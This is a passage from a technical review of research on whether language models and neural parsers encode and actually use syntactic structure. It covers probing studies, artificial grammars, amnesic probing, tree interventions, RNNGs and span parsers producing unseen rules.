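A structural probe learns only the distances in dependency trees, and a grammar could record more than that. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each tree, the pronoun depends directly on the verb "eat" or "ate", so the distance between them is always 1. A probe that measured only this distance would give the same result for all three. Chen and Chin trained probes on 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most layers of every model, "he" and "ate" were closer than "him" and "eat" in the first question, while "him" and "eat" in the second were further apart. The differences were modest, about 5% to 20% of the usual distance.

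Chen and Chin explain the pattern with Noam Chomsky's theory that the mind builds sentences in blocks called phases. A clause with a tensed verb is a complete block, which keeps "he" and "ate" together, but a boundary falls between "him" and "to eat". A more ordinary explanation combines two causes. In the second question, the word "to" separates the pair, and structural probes are sensitive to how close together words are. In the third, "he" and "ate" have the forms of a normal subject and verb, which would have been common in the probe's training data.

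To rule this out, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and changed the model's internal vector for the main verb. For example, while the model processed "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced the vector for "expect" with one for a verb like "think". In 8 of the 13 models, such swaps moved the pronoun closer to its verb and further from "what", or the reverse, in the direction the theory predicted. Swaps between two verbs of the same kind had no consistent effect. The main verb's vector therefore contains information about the kind of clause that follows, and this information affects the vectors of later words. This does not show that models represent phases, and Chen and Chin do not settle whether the models' output depends on this information.

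The finding matters even without the theory. Klein and Manning had to mark verb forms by hand before their grammar could tell infinitives from finite verbs, but language models evidently make a similar distinction without such marking.

### Languages with a known grammar

Nobody knows the true grammar of English, and a network that does well on English text could always be relying on meaning instead of grammar. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing a grammar, generating text from it and training a network on that text. The words then have no meaning beyond their place in the grammar. Researchers can compare what the network learned with the correct tree, or with the exact probability of every possible tree. They can also generate unlimited new text, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing sentences.

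In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars that are much harder to parse than English newspaper text. A root symbol expands in six steps into a string of up to 729 symbols, each a 1, 2 or 3. Most of the grammars have only three symbols at each level, so the same short sequence can come from many sources, and deciding how to divide a string may require looking at all of it. By contrast, a transformer with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank.

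They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next symbol in such strings. The models learned to complete strings almost without grammatical errors. A linear probe then predicted, for each position, the symbol above it at every level of the tree. For the hardest grammar, the accuracies were:

| Level of the tree | Untrained GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with fixed attention | DeBERTa |
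|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the string | 71.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 49.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Third | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Fourth | 59.1% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| Just below the root | 68.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 77.5% |

The version of GPT-2 used here encodes the relative positions of symbols. Training made a large difference at every level. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, learned to fill in missing symbols instead of predicting the next one, and its vectors were clearly worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that about 20 surrounding symbols are usually enough to fill a gap, so the model rarely needs the top of the tree. As with the network that only copied its input, what a network learns about structure depends on what its task requires.

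This probe could use the vectors of the whole string. When Allen-Zhu and Li restricted it to the position where a constituent ends and, at most, the adjacent positions, it could still identify the constituent in GPT-2, but in DeBERTa it could not identify constituents higher in the tree. The location matters because CKY would build the S in "The flight includes a meal" from a stored NP that ends at "flight" and a stored VP that ends at "meal". If a transformer stores each constituent at its last word, it needs to fetch information from "flight" when it processes "meal".

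The attention patterns matched this. A transformer's attention depends heavily on distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention between positions the same distance apart. The remaining attention was strongest between the end of one constituent and the nearest end of another. They conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, the method CKY uses to solve a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones.

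The evidence for storage is strong, but the evidence for the computation is weaker, and the table gives one reason to doubt it. In the version with fixed attention, each part of the attention averaged over a set number of preceding symbols, whatever they were. It could not favour the ends of constituents, yet its vectors contained the symbols above each position just as reliably, and it matched the grammar's probabilities better than the original GPT-2 did. Attention to the ends of constituents is therefore only one way for a transformer to obtain this information.

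In another experiment, they used a vocabulary of 300 words and let each symbol at the bottom of the grammar stand for a set of them, as N stands for all nouns. After training, words from the same set had similar input vectors. The model had learned the words' categories, one of the main things a lexicon supplied, purely from where the words occurred.

The artificial text in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues was closer to English, since they took its grammar from the Penn Treebank. They also proved why a model that fills in missing words might learn about constituents at all. For text from a PCFG, the inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions. If the word at position *i* is missing, the outside probabilities β of its possible tags *A* give the probability of a word *w* in the gap:

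P(*w* | rest) = Σ_A β(*A*, *i*, *i*) · P(*A* → *w*) / Σ_A β(*A*, *i*, *i*)

If N were the only possible tag for the blank in "The ___ includes a meal", "flight" would have a probability of 0.02 and "meal" 0.01, as in the toy grammar's lexicon. These are the true probabilities, so no method can improve on them. A model could make the same predictions in another way, but the proof shows that predicting words well and working out a sentence's structure are closely connected tasks.

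Zhao and colleagues then asked whether a transformer could run the algorithm. Their exact construction handles one span length per layer. For a 25-word sentence and the treebank grammar's 1,600 symbols, it needs 50 layers, each with 1,600 attention heads (separate attention patterns), and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads, and vectors of 768 numbers. They reduced the 1,600 heads to 15 by keeping only the most frequent symbols and compressing their probabilities. F1 for unlabelled constituents on the treebank fell from 78.8 to 71.3.

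The smaller construction needs 51 layers for 25 words, but their trained models had at most 12, and one with three layers did nearly as well as the largest. The trained models therefore cannot have been running the algorithm in this way, and at most had found a shortcut to similar results. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) likewise constructs transformers that carry out the parsing algorithm described by Allen-Zhu and Li. Such proofs establish that a transformer can parse but leave open whether training produces one that does.

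Knowing the grammar also makes it possible to calculate a ceiling for a probe's score, which nobody can do for a treebank of real English. On the artificial text, the inside-outside algorithm had the true grammar but reached an F1 of only 81.6, because many of the sentences are ambiguous. A probe with one small hidden layer recovered trees from the 12-layer transformer's vectors with an F1 of 73.7, about nine tenths of that ceiling. Word vectors without context gave less than 41.

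The same probe, trained only on artificial text, scored 67.0 on real newspaper sentences, compared with 71.3 for one trained on the treebank. Neither the language model nor this probe was trained on real sentences, so word meanings could not have helped. This result complements the experiment with invented words by showing that a transformer can learn a good deal of usable syntax from word order and categories alone.

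It is uncertain how far findings from artificial text apply to ordinary language models. The grammar is the only regularity to learn in artificial text, but in real text, meanings and common phrases also help to predict words, and a model might rely on them instead of tracking constituents.

### A review of 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews research on syntax in transformer language models up to July 2025, covering 337 articles with more than 3,000 separate results. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Most of the 56 that compared layers found it strongest in the middle layers, though usually present in the others too. Blevins and colleagues found the same middle-layer peak in their language model, but it is an LSTM and therefore outside the review.

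The 85% is the share of studies that reported success. It does not measure how much syntax the models contain, and Graichen and colleagues note that journals and conferences tend to favour positive results. They also found that probes succeeded about equally often for all kinds of syntax, while the models' performance varied. On a standard English test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the typical score was above 85% for agreement, such as "the keys are", but below 75% for constructions that depend more on meaning, such as the use of "any" and "ever". If probe scores reflected how well a model handles a construction, we would expect them to vary similarly.

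About 81% of the methods were observational: they changed nothing inside the model, so they could not establish what information it used. The results also came from a narrow range of models, with BERT alone accounting for 30% and BERT and its variants together for 58%.

English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. That is a poor basis for general conclusions, because English has few word endings and relatively fixed word order, and a network can infer much of its structure from neighbouring words. In results that Graichen and colleagues gathered from 113 languages, accuracy fell by about seven points with each step down a scale of how much digital text and software a language has.

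## Does changing decodable structure change what a network does?

Probes can find approximate syntax trees in a language model's vectors, but the model might never use those trees. Retraining with words removed tests a different network from the original. A more direct test is an intervention, in which researchers change the vectors inside a trained network while it runs and observe its output. If deleting the information that "keys" is plural made BERT rate "the keys is" as more likely than "the keys are", BERT was probably using that information.

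### Information that the task does not need

A network can encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the LSTM choose. For comparison, they trained other LSTMs on the same number of sentence pairs with varied tenses. They repeated this with data in which every subject was singular, and again with data in which every object was singular. They then trained probes to predict each property from the sentence vectors, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

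| Property | Word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Learned from scratch | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | Learned from scratch | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | Learned from scratch | 63.9% | 63.8% |

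The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but some remained without them. The test used different words from the probes' training data, so the probes had not simply memorized which verbs are in the past tense.

In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues had the LSTM decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes did far better than chance at telling from a string's vector whether it contained a *c*, although the *c* was irrelevant to the answer. They did worse when the LSTM had smaller vectors. Nothing in training penalizes a network for keeping useless information, so it may discard such information only when its vectors are too small to hold everything.

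Much larger models also encode details of an image that a question about it doesn't mention. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that process both images and text whether a picture contained a certain object. Probes could predict the colours and the number of the other objects almost perfectly from the models' internal vectors.

A parser might likewise not use the parent labels that can be decoded from its phrase vectors. The labels could be decodable only because a phrase's vector overlaps with its parent's.

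### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting a property from a network's vectors to see whether the network gets worse at its task. They use linear probes to find what to delete. For a property with two values, such a probe needs only one weighted sum, plus a constant. If **θ** is the list of weights, only the part of the vector **r** that lies in the direction of **θ** affects the answer. Subtracting that part gives

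**r**′ = **r** − (**θ** · **r** / ‖**θ**‖²) **θ**

If the vector is (3, 1) and the weights are (1, 1), the weighted sum is 4 and ‖**θ**‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The weighted sum of this new vector is 0. The formula gives every other vector a weighted sum of 0 too, so the probe always gives the same answer.

A network may encode a property in several directions, so the method repeats this step:

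1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from all the vectors.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and continue until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Run the network, apply all the removals to its vectors at the chosen layer, and let it continue from there.

Removing anything from a vector could do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They counted only the damage beyond that control as evidence that the network uses the property.

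They applied the method to the 768-number vectors in BERT's last layer, just before BERT predicts a word. They hid one word at a time and measured how often BERT predicted it correctly. With intact vectors, BERT was right 57.0% of the time on the text used for the first three properties below and 57.7% on the text used for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words predicted, random directions removed | Words predicted, property removed |
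|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed word category | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Broad word category | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Removing information about broad word categories, such as noun and verb, had the clearest effect. It lowered BERT's accuracy by 21 points more than removing random directions did. Most of the loss was on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT evidently relies on word categories to predict what kind of word fits a gap.

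When the word BERT had to predict was masked, the result for dependency labels was uninformative, because the procedure removed more directions than the vector has numbers. This erased the whole vector, and the random control did too. When BERT could see the word, removing dependency labels lowered its accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing random directions lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but a five-point difference after removing 738 of 768 directions is weak evidence for that.

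Phrase boundaries are the property closest to constituents. A probe could find the start of a phrase about as accurately as a word's broad category, yet removing the boundary information lowered performance by less than one point more than the control did. Removing it from the middle layers lowered performance somewhat more, so BERT may use phrase boundaries early but not in the last layer.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance for word prediction (about 0.09) when BERT could see the words. But with only six properties, a correlation had to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relation. The contrast between word categories and phrase boundaries is more persuasive.

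### Removing too little or too much

The method removes only what a linear probe can use, so later layers may still work out the property from what is left. In an experiment where BERT could see the words, Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad word categories from one of its first seven layers. Probes for those categories on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So if an early removal leaves the output unchanged, the later layers may have recovered the property.

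The opposite problem is that removing a property may also remove other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to BERT as an extra vector and retrained its output layer. Restoring the broad word category raised accuracy on hidden words from 33.3% to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. Restoring the dependency label raised it to only 20.5%, so that removal had destroyed much other information. The recovery for word categories suggests that little else was lost, but it isn't conclusive, because the correct category is a strong hint about a hidden word and could have made up for the loss of something unrelated.

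*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) answers this objection better. It had BERT choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and deleted information about number from the vector of either the subject or the gap. Deleting it from the subject lowered accuracy only when done in the first eight layers, and deleting it from the gap only when done in the last few. The information therefore seems to travel from the subject to the gap in between.

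They then swapped the directions, removing the verb number directions from nouns and the noun number directions at the gap. Neither removal had any effect. If the procedure simply damaged vectors, these removals should have done harm too.

Lasri and colleagues also trained a single probe on nouns and verbs together. It identified grammatical number almost perfectly for both, but removing its directions at the gap hardly affected BERT's choice of verb. A very accurate probe can therefore rely on directions the network doesn't use for the task, even when the network does use the property.

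### Changing the tree

Deletion can show that a network uses a property, but not whether it does so correctly. If BERT represents the structure of an ambiguous sentence, changing its vectors from one reading to the other should change its predictions as grammar requires. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this with sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, or "was" if she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling.

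The two readings have different dependency trees. When "dog" alone is the subject, it is one link away from "falling". When "the boy and the dog" is the subject, "boy" heads the group and "dog" is two links away. Tucker and colleagues trained probes to predict such distances, as in the structural probe, and found that a version with three layers worked best. They then kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted BERT's vectors **z** in many small steps:

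**z** ← **z** − η ∇L(*p*(**z**), *s*′)

Here *p*(**z**) is the set of distances the probe predicts, *s*′ is the set of distances in the chosen tree, L measures the difference between them, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L shows how to change each number in the vectors to reduce the difference. Once the probe's output matched the chosen tree, BERT's remaining layers processed the altered vectors.

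On 243 such sentences, the plural tree made plural verbs more probable than the singular tree did when the change was made at any layer from 4 to 21. At layers 6 to 14, among others, the plural tree also raised their probability above its original value. Another 60 sentences were like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the gap can contain a new subject such as "she" or an adverb such as "immediately". The choice of tree had the expected effect on these sentences at layers 5 to 19. All these differences were statistically significant.

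The altered vectors may be unlike any that BERT would produce from a real sentence. Tiny, meaningless changes to a photograph can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and the same kind of calculation might find meaningless changes to a vector that alter a probe's output. Tucker and colleagues reply that both trees are valid readings of the sentence, and that they looked for changes in BERT's predictions as well as the probe's. Random damage would be unlikely to favour plural verbs in one set of sentences and adverbs in the other, matching the chosen tree each time. This doesn't establish that the altered vectors are natural, but comparing them with BERT's vectors for similar sentences that have only one reading would be a further check.

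The method had no consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. For example, after "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the model was asked who had the telescope. The method changed the probe's tree as intended, but the model's answers did not change accordingly. Tucker and colleagues thought that this model might not use syntax.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* If a vector contained two copies of the tree, and the probe used one while the network used the other, changing the probe's copy would not affect the network's output. They found signs of such duplication in BERT. By their estimate, the first half of its vector for a word contained about 3.2 bits of information about the word's depth in the tree, and the second half about 3.8. The whole vector contained only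 3.9, so the halves must largely repeat each other.

They therefore set random parts of the vectors to zero while training the probe, which forced it to use every copy. Interventions with these probes changed the output of fine-tuned models where the earlier method had found no effect. Adding syntactic information to a question-answering model's vectors could even improve its performance. The earlier negative result was thus probably a failure of the probe.

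### Comparing probe scores with grammatical judgments

If language models rely on the trees that probes find, one might expect models with higher probe scores to make better grammatical judgments. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured the judgments with BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly different unacceptable one, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

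They trained three syntactic probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that picks each word's head. A control probe predicted how similar two words of the same category are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They then fitted a straight line relating each probe's scores to the models' accuracy on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if none existed.

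| Probe | p-value | Variation in accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Structural, with rotation | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head of each word | 0.998 | none |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.165 | 3.2% |
| Control, on the head probe's layers | 0.031 | 11.7% |

None of the syntactic probes was significantly related to overall accuracy, but the control was for one choice of layers. Of the 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, only agreement between words like "herself" and the words they refer to was significantly related to a syntactic probe. The control predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well as that probe predicted accuracy on agreement, so a single relation like this is poor evidence about syntax.

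Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the structural probe found the link that shows which noun the verb must agree with, in sentences where the model chose the right verb. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, they would match in 50% of cases.

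Some of these mismatches may be errors in the probe, because structural probes often make mistakes when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in this example. The model could have represented the right link in a form that the probe didn't detect.

The lack of a relation between probe score and accuracy across models is even weaker evidence that any one model does not use its trees. Suppose that deleting all tree information would lower the accuracy of models A and B by 20 points each. Model A has a probe score of 70 and an accuracy of 85, while B has a probe score of 80 and an accuracy of 83. B is less accurate despite its higher probe score, yet both models depend heavily on trees. Differences in training text, size and knowledge of individual words could also hide the contribution of syntax. The comparison is also imprecise. With 32 models, the structural probe's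 results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in accuracy to a gain of about three points for every ten-point rise in probe score.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making a comparison within each model. They checked whether the structural probe did better on sentences from pairs that the model judged correctly than on sentences from pairs it misjudged. The probe did significantly better in at least five models for only 8 of the 67 sets. This is better evidence that the probe's accuracy is disconnected from the model's judgments, but it still depends on the probe finding the structure that the model uses. They did not test this by changing the model's vectors.

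### Who is leaving?

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, even though "Mary" is closer to "leave". In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 48 sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German. They compared the models' answers with those of linear probes trained to identify the right person.

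The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was largest in the small Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. For sentences of the "promised" type, the model answered only 25% of direct questions correctly, but a probe identified the right person 90% of the time. In the much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct, the probe was always right, while the model chose the correct paraphrase only 58% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the structure but fail to use it when they answer, perhaps because they favour the nearest noun.

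Lu and colleagues' own checks weaken both examples. To find out whether the probes merely recognized verbs like "promised", they tested the probes on verbs missing from their training data. On "promised" sentences, the probes' scores fell by at least 30 points for every smaller model, so the 90% is weak evidence that the small model represents who is leaving. The large model's probe still reached 89% on new verbs. But when they offered this model the two names in both orders and averaged the results, it chose correctly in 94% of the "promised" sentences, so much of its apparent failure depended on how they asked the question.

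The interventions are more informative. In the small model, moving vectors along the probe's direction towards the right person corrected none of its 18 wrong answers, however large the change. Lu and colleagues then copied whole vectors from another sentence, which did change some answers. Vectors from a sentence the model had answered correctly fixed wrong answers up to 37 percentage points more often than vectors from one it had answered incorrectly. This effect was largest at layer 26, although the probe worked best at layer 16. The vectors therefore contained something that mattered for the answer, but moving them along the probe's direction was not enough to change it. A copied vector is also less likely to be unnatural than a moved one, because a real sentence produced it, though it may still fit poorly with the vectors around it.

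### Units shared by types of agreement

Researchers can also look for grammar-sensitive parts of a network without training a probe. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared the activity of seven language models on BLiMP's acceptable and unacceptable sentences. For each of the benchmark's 67 sets, they selected the 1% of units (single numbers in the vectors at a particular layer) whose size differed most clearly between the two kinds of sentence.

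Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. Replacing each unit's value with its average also did more harm than changing random units, so the effect is probably not just due to zero being an unusual value for a unit.

English has agreement between subjects and verbs ("the keys are"), between determiners and nouns ("these keys"), and between words like "herself" and the words they refer to. These three types shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. A grammar-like component for agreement would produce this pattern, but the evidence that the models use the shared units as one is mostly correlational. One could test this by disabling the units selected for determiner-noun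 agreement and checking whether the model also makes more mistakes in subject-verb agreement.

The agreement units also overlap somewhat with units that respond to meaning. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that kept the sentence grammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the 15% overlap between some types of agreement.

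### An intervention on parent labels

None of these experiments shows whether a parser uses the parent labels that Gaddy and colleagues could predict from its vectors. One could start to test this by removing information about the parent label from every span vector in a trained span parser and leaving the rest of the parser unchanged. Unmodified amnesic probing would remove too much, because a phrase's own label helps predict its parent's. Removing everything that predicts the parent label would also remove some information about the phrase's own label, so the parser would get worse even if it didn't use parent labels.

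To avoid this, one could train the probes on phrases that share a label, for example to distinguish NPs under S from NPs under VP, and remove only the directions that these probes use. One control would remove the same number of random directions, and another would remove the directions for a different property that probes decode about as accurately. If F1 fell further than in the controls, the label scorer was probably using information about parents. One should also repeat the test on the version of the parser that labels each span independently. If information about parents makes its separate decisions fit together, removing that information should lower the share of its outputs that are valid trees from the usual 94.5%.

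This test cannot show that information about one phrase affects the parser's decision about another, because the scorer treats each span separately. Showing that would require changing the vectors inside the encoder. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", "with the telescope" is a PP in both readings, but its parent is an NP if the boy has the telescope and a VP if the girl does. "The boy with the telescope" is a constituent only in the first case.

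The PP "with the telescope" runs from position 5 to position 8, and the larger phrase "the boy with the telescope" runs from position 3 to position 8. One could train a probe to predict the PP's parent from the first LSTM layer's output at position 5, then change that output so that the prediction switches from VP to NP. Position 5 is not an end of the larger phrase, so the change could affect that phrase's vector only through the second LSTM layer. If the parser uses the PP's parent as a grammar rule would, the larger phrase's NP score should rise.

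An increase with the probe's direction but not with random directions would be good evidence that the parser uses the information the probe decodes. Copying in the output at position 5 from sentences with only one sensible reading would test whether a naturally occurring vector has the same effect. If nothing changed, one would need to repeat the test with a probe trained to use every copy of the information before concluding that the parser ignores it.

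Gaddy and colleagues did not carry out such an intervention, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. In the closest experiments, Tucker and colleagues changed the tree of an ambiguous sentence, but they used BERT, which predicts words rather than trees.

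## Does adding explicit grammar still improve neural parsers?

If a network has already learned the information in a grammar, adding that grammar should not improve its parsing. Similarly, sibling features barely improved graph-based dependency parsers that used an LSTM encoder.

Adding explicit grammar can improve a parser even if the network already had access to the same information. If the added grammar comes from the parser's own training trees, it may only make good weights easier to find. A network that doesn't know the grammar may also gain little from the addition, because the test may hardly require that knowledge. If only 2% of constituents depended on knowing a rule, raising accuracy on these from 50% to 60% would raise overall accuracy by just 0.2 points. Unusual rules, unfamiliar kinds of text and small treebanks are therefore better tests than another score on the Penn Treebank.

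### Training a parser on siblings

Cui and colleagues trained their span parser, a version of Kitaev and Klein's with BERT, on two extra tasks. In the first, a second scorer takes a span vector and predicts the pattern of siblings that the span covers. For "put the book on the table", the pattern is VBD NP PP, where VBD is the past-tense verb.

The second task concerns which labels can occur inside which patterns. The training trees supply a table of yes-or-no answers, and the network has to reproduce it:

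Ŷ = σ(**W**_label **U** **W**_patternᵀ)

**W**_label contains the weights the parser's ordinary scorer uses for each label, and **W**_pattern contains the second scorer's weights for each pattern. **U** is another learned matrix, and σ turns every number into a value between 0 and 1. If an NP occurs inside VBD NP PP in the training trees, the value for that pair should be close to 1. The formula contains no span vectors, so it can affect the encoder only indirectly, through the label weights, although Cui and colleagues write that it forces the encoder to understand the grammar rules.

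After training, the parser works exactly as before and consults no rules. These are the F1 scores on the test sets:

| Training | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.72 | 91.98 |
| With pattern prediction | 95.78 | 92.13 |
| With both extra tasks | 95.92 | 92.31 |

Together, the two tasks remove between 4% and 5% of the errors, which are small but statistically significant gains. Both use only the treebank's own trees, so the ordinary parser had the same information.

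The extra tasks also raised the ordinary parser's low F1 for patterns of three siblings. F1 for patterns of two siblings rose too, although the parser never trained on them directly. This suggests that the parser learned more about siblings. But any second task might have helped as much. One could test this by replacing the patterns with something unrelated to siblings, such as the categories of the words at a span's two ends.

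### Building phrases inside the network

A recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, makes the tree part of the network's computation. It has no list of permitted rules. Instead, it generates a sentence and its tree together, using three kinds of action: opening a phrase with a given label, generating a word, and closing a phrase. For "The flight includes a meal", it opens an S and an NP, generates "The" and "flight", closes the NP, opens a VP and so on. The probability of a sentence *x* with a tree *y* is the product of the probabilities of the actions:

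*p*(*x*, *y*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

When a phrase closes, a small network combines the phrase's label and the vectors of its parts into a single vector. That vector replaces the parts on a stack, so the parser treats the phrase as one unit in later decisions.

Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, tested how much this composition matters. An RNNG normally bases each action on three sources: the stack, the words generated so far and the list of past actions. They retrained it without some of these sources. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of words the model chooses between when predicting the next one, so lower is better.

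| Sources available | Test F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| No past actions | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| No list of words | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| No stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |

Without the stack, the model can still reconstruct the partly built tree from the words and actions, but it has to learn how they fit together. It predicted words barely better than an ordinary LSTM language model, which had a perplexity of 113.4. Composition therefore helped a good deal, even though it added no information.

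In the dependency parsers of de Lhoneux and colleagues, by contrast, composition made almost no difference when the encoder read the sentence in both directions. An RNNG has no such encoder, because it generates the words one by one and cannot read ahead. Composition alone doesn't explain the RNNG's high F1 either. A version that composes phrases but doesn't model the words scored 91.2, below Gaddy and colleagues' span parser. Kitaev and Klein's later span parser, which uses a transformer and no composition, was about as accurate as the best RNNG.

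Kuncoro and colleagues then replaced the composition network with one that computes a weighted average of a phrase's parts, to see which part counted most. Lexicalized grammars had used hand-written rules to identify this part, called the head. In "the final hour", the noun had a weight of 0.81, the adjective 0.18 and the article 0, which agrees with the rule that nouns head noun phrases. But in a verb phrase consisting of "handle" and a noun phrase, the verb had a weight of 0.09 and the noun phrase 0.91, whereas the verb is the head under every standard set of head rules.

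The weights agreed with hand-written rules less often than the paper's abstract implies when it says they largely agree. When the researchers converted treebank trees into dependency trees, taking the part of each phrase with the largest weight as its head, 49.8% of words had the same head as under Michael Collins's rules and 40.4% had the same head as under Stanford's. This measure is harsh because one changed choice can affect several words. If "tennis" became the head of the verb phrase in "She plays tennis", it would also head the sentence, and all three words would have different heads. The model had learned that phrases have a main part, but the part it weighted most was often not the one linguists choose.

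In a last experiment, they trained the model on trees that had brackets but no labels. F1 for unlabelled constituents was 93.5, compared with 94.2 when the training trees had labels. On a two-dimensional plot, the phrase vectors still formed groups that largely matched the treebank's categories. So a network can apparently infer much of what the labels express from the words and phrase boundaries. A probe for the missing labels would show how much, which the plot doesn't.

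Researchers still use RNNGs to model how people process sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports average F1 scores between 85.0 and 92.3 on the Penn Treebank for different versions of the RNNG. These versions were trained on trees produced by Kitaev and Klein's parser, which scores about 95.

### Rules that never occurred in training

Unlike a grammar read directly from a treebank, a span parser can produce rules that the treebank lacks, because it labels each span without checking what lies below it. A rule here is a parent label together with the complete sequence of labels directly below it. In *What's in a Span?*, Dakota and Kübler (2021) examined how well a span parser produces unseen rules in 11 treebanks. They trained Kitaev and Klein's parser, with BERT, on only about 5,000 sentences from each treebank and tested it on 500. The small training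 sets made unseen rules more common.

| Treebank | Unseen rules in the correct trees | Unseen rules in the output | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 255 | 301 | 92 |
| German | 442 | 473 | 209 |
| Hungarian | 364 | 381 | 204 |
| Korean | 244 | 199 | 27 |
| Chinese | 47 | 188 | 11 |
| Polish | 14 | 87 | 2 |

The parser found 56% of the unseen rules in Hungarian and 36% in English, far more than it could have found by copying whole rules from the training trees. But only 31% of the unseen rules in its English output were right, compared with about 92% of the familiar ones. When it got an unseen rule wrong, it made the phrase too flat about three times as often as it gave the phrase too much internal structure.

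A grammar that banned unseen rules would have removed 85 mistakes and two correct rules in Polish, but 264 mistakes and 209 correct rules in German. The parser would also have had to replace the banned rules, and the replacements might have been wrong too. Dakota and Kübler think that extra constraints could reduce the overproduction, but doubt that the same constraints would suit every treebank.

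An older grammar might also have done better than a ban on unseen rules suggests. Klein and Manning's grammar could produce some unseen rules because they had broken long rules into steps. Dakota and Kübler did not run such a grammar on the same sentences, so their results don't show which kind of parser handles unseen rules better. Ordinary English scores could not show this either, because only 2.7% of the rules in the English test sentences were unseen, even with this small training set.

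### New kinds of text

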